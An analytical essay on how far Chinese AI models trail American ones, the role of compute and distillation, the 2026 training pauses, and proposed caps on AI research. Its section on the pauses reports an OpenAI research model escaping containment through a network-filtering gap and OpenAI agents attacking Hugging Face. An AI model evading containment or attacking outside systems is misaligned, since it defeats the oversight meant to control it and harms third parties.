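Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. R1 appeared four months after o1-preview and scored only 3 points below o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. The widely quoted $5.6 million covers only V3's final training, at an assumed chip rental price, and leaves out earlier research and experiments.

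### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that period came from the United States. In November 2026, Amodei of Anthropic estimated that the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Sources disagree about the trend. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, finds that open models, many of them Chinese, have taken half as long to catch up with each new generation of closed ones. A 2026 online discussion is titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One participant, discussing a US government evaluation from that May, thought DeepSeek's model was well tuned for public benchmarks but weaker than GPT-5.5 on unseen tasks. The participant noted that only the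 government could run some of the tests, so outsiders could not check them.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI narrowed the gap further in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 was only about a month old at the time. Moonshot chose which results to publish, and K3 still lost to Fable 5 on most of them, so Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), overstates the result.

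### Efficiency, chips and distillation

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Export controls can't be the only reason for the difference, since Anthropic also had more money to spend.

A tenfold shortage of compute would by itself produce a lag of roughly this size. In Meta's Llama families, ten times as much training compute added 8 to 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, so 8 to 15 points is equivalent to 7 to 13 months of progress. If this is right, Chinese companies have got about as much out of their compute as American ones, or slightly more. The comparison is loose because the tenfold gap is in total spending on compute rather than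 the size of training runs.

Epoch AI argues that an efficiency improvement can narrow the gap between two companies only if it helps the one with less compute more. The improvements Chinese companies develop themselves probably don't. Scarce chips give researchers a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek's attention method and GRPO are real advances. But researchers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and some improvements help more in larger training runs. American companies also pay researchers more, with junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic about twice those at DeepSeek. Most of the notable inventions, including Transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

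Companies can also copy each other's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of o1. But a company that learns a method on the day a rival releases it still needs perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training, which suggests that they can't simply copy finished training methods.

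Distillation gives followers a more one-sided advantage. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills. For example, Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed similar open models despite training on one-sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of the process. Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

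The distilled versions of R1 also show the limits of this approach. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Hard mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

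Smaller models lost more ability. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than elsewhere. In an essay from April 2026, three months before Kimi K3, Epoch AI concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap but probably doesn't close it.

Reuters later examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents show that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

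An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation (training on another model's outputs) was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The documents show that many teams used outputs from American models, but not how much this helped, because nobody trained the same Chinese models without those outputs.

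Chinese developers also learn from one another. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people interviewed by aiproem said that DeepSeek releases a strong pretrained model and other companies close the remaining gap through post-training. Many companies therefore benefit from the compute that one company used. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that some American developers now build products on Chinese open models too.

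Some compute evaded the controls. Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI notes that companies can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services. Without a reliable count of these chips, outsiders can easily mistake hidden compute for efficiency. DeepSeek could legally buy the 2,048 H800s it reported using for V3, so hidden compute isn't needed to explain that model. It could matter more for a model as large as Kimi K3.

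The evidence best supports a combined explanation, in which legally bought and smuggled chips limited the compute gap, and good engineering and distillation partly made up for the rest. A limit on one country's compute seems to have kept its companies months behind without stopping them. A worldwide limit would probably have a larger effect, because followers would have no better-equipped leader to learn from. A research cut in only one country would have a similar weakness, because its companies could still copy foreign methods.

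### The pauses of 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a gap in network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. After this incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It announced the pause on 25 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the pause affected only internal development, and that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running.

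During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company abandoned the training run involved in the incident and planned a new one. In August it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. TechSpot reports that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

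The announced limits did not cover experiments on smaller models, and researchers could still analyse earlier results and write code. Even a complete halt would have been hard to detect, because eleven days of progress at 14 points a year is only about 0.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Other changes at OpenAI would also obscure any effect. On 28 September, the company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), so release dates no longer closely track what the company could build. Its new monitoring also adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If this left 20% less compute for experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would slow by about 10%. Over a year, about five weeks of progress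 would be lost, more than were lost to the September pause itself.

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he supports slowing down but considers a full halt neither feasible nor desirable. He has called for keeping the chip controls on China.

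Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, stresses that research at Anthropic continued during the pretraining delay and projects that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some new models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training. Since post-training has produced some of the largest recent gains, a delay in pretraining need not delay the next improvement. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

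The delay had not ended by early December, so its full effect could not yet have shown. Six weeks of progress at the recent pace is about 1.6 points, similar to the differences between models that dprkay thinks are versions of the same pretrained model.

Both companies held back large training runs while most research continued, so the pauses are better evidence about the effects of interrupting training than about the effects of cutting research. Anthropic came closer to cutting research by reassigning researchers and deciding to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with capabilities research. But it announced these steps together with the training delay, and outsiders would need internal records of staff time, experiments and compute to separate their effects.

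## Estimates of what limits on AI research would do

Past restrictions don't show how much a deliberate limit on capabilities research would delay dangerous AI, because they were too short or left too many other routes open. Estimates for current proposals therefore rely on models, judgement and records of earlier research. Some proposals would limit researchers and what they share, while others would limit compute for research or the largest training runs.

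### People and publication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would restrict research directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until developers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to move to a monitored facility.

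The treaty restricts research because better methods would undermine the limits on training. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce the same capability. If it falls tenfold a year, as in Ho's 2026 estimate, this would take two years. The real times would probably be longer, because researchers could no longer test ideas in large models.

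According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the restrictions would cover training methods that "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or greatly reduce the compute needed. They would also cover more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites, which would make training harder to monitor. An international body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor, and no member country could conduct, assist or share banned research. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

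The banned research would be hard to define, because people often can't tell how much a method will help until someone tests it at scale. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 and tested it on translation, which looks like a narrow application. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was also much smaller in small training runs than in large ones, so a careful reviewer at the time could easily have approved the research.

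Small experiments are also hard to detect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that the Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Together, those chips were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, so the treaty's chip monitoring would have missed them. Inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips. MIRI proposes national enforcement agencies, confidential channels for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and the use of intelligence services. It also cites a programme that gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work.

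An imperfect ban could still slow research considerably. Companies could not openly hire people for banned projects or sell the results, and a group that secretly found a better method would still need many chips to use it at scale, though fewer as methods became more efficient. Scher and colleagues believe that the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but warn that new development methods could make it less effective. They also acknowledge that countries do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

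Greenblatt's formula implies, as a rough estimate, that a ban removing nine-tenths of research labour but leaving experiment compute unchanged would slow software progress to 28% of its previous pace (0.1^0.55). But labour includes AI assistance, which Cotra estimates may already make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. If that estimate is right, a limit on the number of researchers could lose much of its effect as the AI improved.

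### Waiting periods for AI assistants

Amodei has suggested a rule that would limit AI labour by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates have wide ranges and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout.

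The later milestone moves by more than the waiting period, presumably because the delays accumulate. Each new model arrives later and so starts helping to build its successor later. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group where Lifland works, has also considered a nine-month wait. Its *How to pace the US frontier* notes that such a rule has its largest effect when AI is speeding up research the most. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research may therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

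To enforce a waiting period, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. An employee might use the same assistant to fix a customer's software and to improve a training program. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions with some trial and error.

### A cap on capabilities compute

Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, propose capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as MIRI's treaty.

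Companies would log every job on their chips and sort the jobs by purpose. They would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under the cap, it could use the freed chips to serve more customers or do safety research. The cap covers training runs and AI research assistants as well as experiments.

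The following calculation is separate from Larsen and Dean's estimate. It uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that the cap changes only experiment compute, which falls in proportion to the company's capabilities share:

pace under the cap ÷ pace before = (15/64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

Software progress would therefore continue at about 52% of its earlier pace. The result depends on how well labour can replace compute:

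| Assumption about labour and compute | Pace under the cap |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 52% |
| Cotra's equal exponents of 0.5 | 48% |
| Good substitutes (elasticity of 2.58) | 60% |
| Poor substitutes (elasticity of 0.5) | 40% |
| No substitution | 23% |

At 52% of the original pace, 13 months of progress would take 25 months. A steady slowdown of this size would therefore delay the intelligence explosion by one year if it were otherwise about 13 months away, and by longer if it were further off. The length of the delay thus depends about as much on the forecast date as on how much the cap slows progress.

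Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that compute shortages may not hold back a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. If AI researchers could make up for most of the missing experiments, a compute cap would slow progress less. Even with the high elasticity in the table, however, the pace would fall to 60% of its earlier level. The cap would also reduce the supply of AI researchers, because running them on capabilities work counts towards the 15%. If AI did all the research and its labour fell in proportion to compute, both inputs, and therefore the pace, would fall to 23% of their earlier levels.

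Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic also supports this kind of rule. If extra research compute explains much of the company's recent speed-up, limiting that compute should remove much of it, though the evidence for that explanation is indirect.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

A cap on AI research needs a definition that companies can't easily get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute for safety work and for customers. Public access also spreads power, as well as information about what the models can do.

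In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield prefer to count harmless work as capabilities research rather than leave harmful work uncapped. They treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. Ignoring such activities makes sense for a compute budget, but it leaves small experiments and theoretical work almost unrestricted.

Companies could still cheat by relabelling projects or moving work to someone else's chips. For example, an outside firm could use a company's public model to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. Larsen and Dean believe thorough auditing could limit errors to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the cap. If a company hid that share of its total compute, its real capabilities share would be 21%, and the earlier calculation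 would give a pace of 61% instead of 52%.

Much safety research also improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving perhaps 25% of compute for safety work and requiring companies to publish the code and results, with some exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals. This is almost the opposite of MIRI's treaty, which would forbid sharing banned research. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of the published safety work, which would make it less useful.

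The group made similar assumptions when it modelled a stricter policy, in which companies spend 70% of their compute on customers, 25% on published safety research and 5% on capabilities research. It assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research, and that the policy would begin once AI could fully automate software engineering. Leaving out this benefit would make the estimated slowdown too large.

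### How much compute past innovations needed

Barnett, who works at MIRI, used the historical record to test whether compute limits would block innovation. He identified 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments in the original paper and estimated the speed of the chips. The table gives some examples, with speed in trillions of FLOP a second (an H100 chip can perform about 1,000).

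| Innovation | Compute for the experiments | Speed of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise signals | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to divide training among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the 36 innovations. Nine of the 36 required negligible compute. Some of these nine were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could verify without training a whole model, although the short tests often needed many chips.

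Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the estimates leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at larger scales. They also exclude post-training and the unpublished methods of leading companies. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably have used their compute more carefully, so some of the innovations counted as blocked might still have appeared.

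The count also gives every innovation equal weight. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the estimated gain. Either cap would have allowed the Transformer, but the Chinchilla correction took a series of expensive training runs. Forethought points out that researchers would also need to test other scale-dependent methods at several sizes.

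The compute used to develop each innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP. Barnett expects that, if current trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware about as fast as 1,000 H100s. A cap on compute at that level might begin to slow progress.

A 15% share of a large company's compute is far above that level. OpenAI could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours using 15% of its estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed. Larsen and Dean's cap would therefore still allow almost any single experiment but reduce how many a company could run. Barnett's results are more relevant to strict limits like MIRI's, and give little reason to expect a percentage cap to fail.

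### Limits on large training runs

Interrupting a single training run seems to achieve much less. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. Researchers can keep running experiments during those weeks, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

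A lasting reduction in compute would have a larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has been growing exponentially. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, because software progress slows as well. If software instead kept improving tenfold a year while training compute grew fivefold, halving compute's growth rate on a log scale would reduce total growth by only about 21%. The two forecasts differ because they are based on different assumptions about whether new methods depend on compute.

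Limits could instead depend on what a model can do. Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objects to basing these limits on loss.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists Kaplan's three objections. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, and companies can alter the figure by changing how they train or test a model. A limit on loss would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. As Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes Anthropic's position, companies could also use the time spent below a limit to find better training methods.

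For instance, loss did not reflect the improvement from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for such cases by including other measurements. Kaplan favours tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies would find it harder to manipulate several measures at once, but they would also have to agree on what to do when the measures conflicted.

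Limits on training FLOP have a similar weakness. Epoch AI notes that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the European Union's AI Act, so pretraining compute was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers now rely much more on post-training, synthetic data and distillation. MIRI's proposed treaty partly addresses this by setting a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. It would also let officials revise the limits as methods improve.

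Some AI progress would still be possible even if all training stopped. The AI Futures Project considers a rule requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Companies could generate large amounts of training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

### Hardware overhang

One common objection to limits on AI research is that a slowdown would store up progress for later. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set out the underlying idea in a 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. If software is the last obstacle to human-level AI, hardware may already be plentiful when researchers develop that software. Developers could then almost immediately run many copies of the new system, or run it very fast. If hardware is the last obstacle, the change should be more gradual, because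 the first systems would be expensive to run.

A cap on training runs could create a hardware overhang, or a stock of unused compute, and so could a ban on AI research that allowed chip production to continue. The AI Futures Project compares this compute to "dry tinder" and warns that AI could advance very quickly if an international agreement collapsed.

If countries lifted MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and developers returned to runs of 10²⁶, the hundredfold increase in compute might add 16 to 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to a rough estimate based on the gains in Meta's Llama families. That is one to two years of progress at the recent pace, and developers might achieve it in a few months. Better methods or more chips accumulated while the limit was in force would make the jump larger.

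The objection is weaker against policies that also limit chips. MIRI's treaty would put chip production under supervision and restrict research into more efficient chips. Governments could also raise a training limit in stages instead of removing it all at once. The overhang from a one-year percentage cap would probably be smaller, because companies would keep training and testing models throughout.

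An overhang also doesn't cancel the delay. If a limit lasted five years and developers then made two years of progress in a few months, dangerous capabilities would still arrive later than without the limit. But during that catch-up, people would have less time to study each new generation of models before the next one arrived. The AI Futures Project considers time late in an intelligence explosion especially valuable, because the risks are greater then and the models can help with safety research. It acknowledges that a constant percentage cap provides most of the extra time earlier.

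### Displacement to other developers

A limit in one country may let developers elsewhere catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore allows sanctions against countries that try to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities they use.

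The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A halt would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less to distil and copy. They could also steal less if American companies used the time to improve their security.

A partial cap would shrink the American lead more slowly than a halt. If China is seven months behind and keeps its present pace while American progress falls to 52% of its earlier pace, China would catch up after about 15 months, or later if it had less to copy. That is only slightly longer than the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean hope to gain, so a cap in the United States alone would leave little margin. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary.

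Katja Grace, who wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, challenged the assumption that a race is inevitable in the 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. If advanced AI is likely to escape its developers' control, the winner of the race would suffer the same disaster as everyone else. A country that understood this would have a selfish reason to slow down, even if it didn't fully trust its rivals. Grace also pointed out that societies have restrained other technologies, including human cloning and some genetic research, despite their possible benefits.

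These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are imperfect guides to AI. Cloning a person offers little military advantage, while governments and companies expect large benefits from better AI. Grace's argument about races also depends on how dangerous governments believe AI to be, since a government that expects to control its AI may still prefer to win. More broadly, Grace argues that people have many ways to slow AI short of a worldwide ban, including regulation and individual decisions not to work on it.

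### Progress from chips and other fields

Much of the hardware and data behind past advances came from outside AI research, so a limit on AI researchers alone would not stop all progress. If chip performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, a developer with a fixed budget and unchanged methods could afford about seven times as much training compute after five years. Judging by the Llama families, this might add 7 to 13 points to its models' capability scores, or roughly six to eleven months of progress at the recent pace.

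Chip improvements alone would therefore bring progress, but much more slowly than the present combination of inputs does. They could also make neglected methods practical, as graphics chips did for neural networks, but researchers would still have to adapt those methods to the chips.

Restricting chips would close more of this route, but it would affect many people outside AI. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to leave most household and personal use unaffected. It matches the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Groups with larger clusters would have to accept monitoring even if they worked on weather or medicine. The AI Futures Project also warns about chips that inspectors do not know exist, and recommends that governments act early to keep their number small.

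### Copying capabilities that already exist

Limits on research do not remove existing capabilities. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it, and others can train their own versions as costs fall. Barnett warns that if costs keep falling, governments may be unable to monitor all the compute that could be used to build a dangerous system.

A limit on AI research would slow the fall in training costs, because the discoveries that make new capabilities possible often also make existing ones cheaper. If the compute needed to reach a given capability now falls tenfold a year, slowing software progress to 52% of its earlier pace would reduce that rate to about 3.3-fold a year. A hundredfold reduction would then take almost four years instead of two.

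Distillation is harder to slow, because it needs little data and much less new research. A limit on frontier development would deprive imitators of stronger models to copy, but they could still copy existing ones. If an existing model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, for example, governments and companies would also need to restrict access to it, protect its weights from theft and fix the vulnerabilities it could exploit. If its weights were already public, only fixing the vulnerabilities would still help much.
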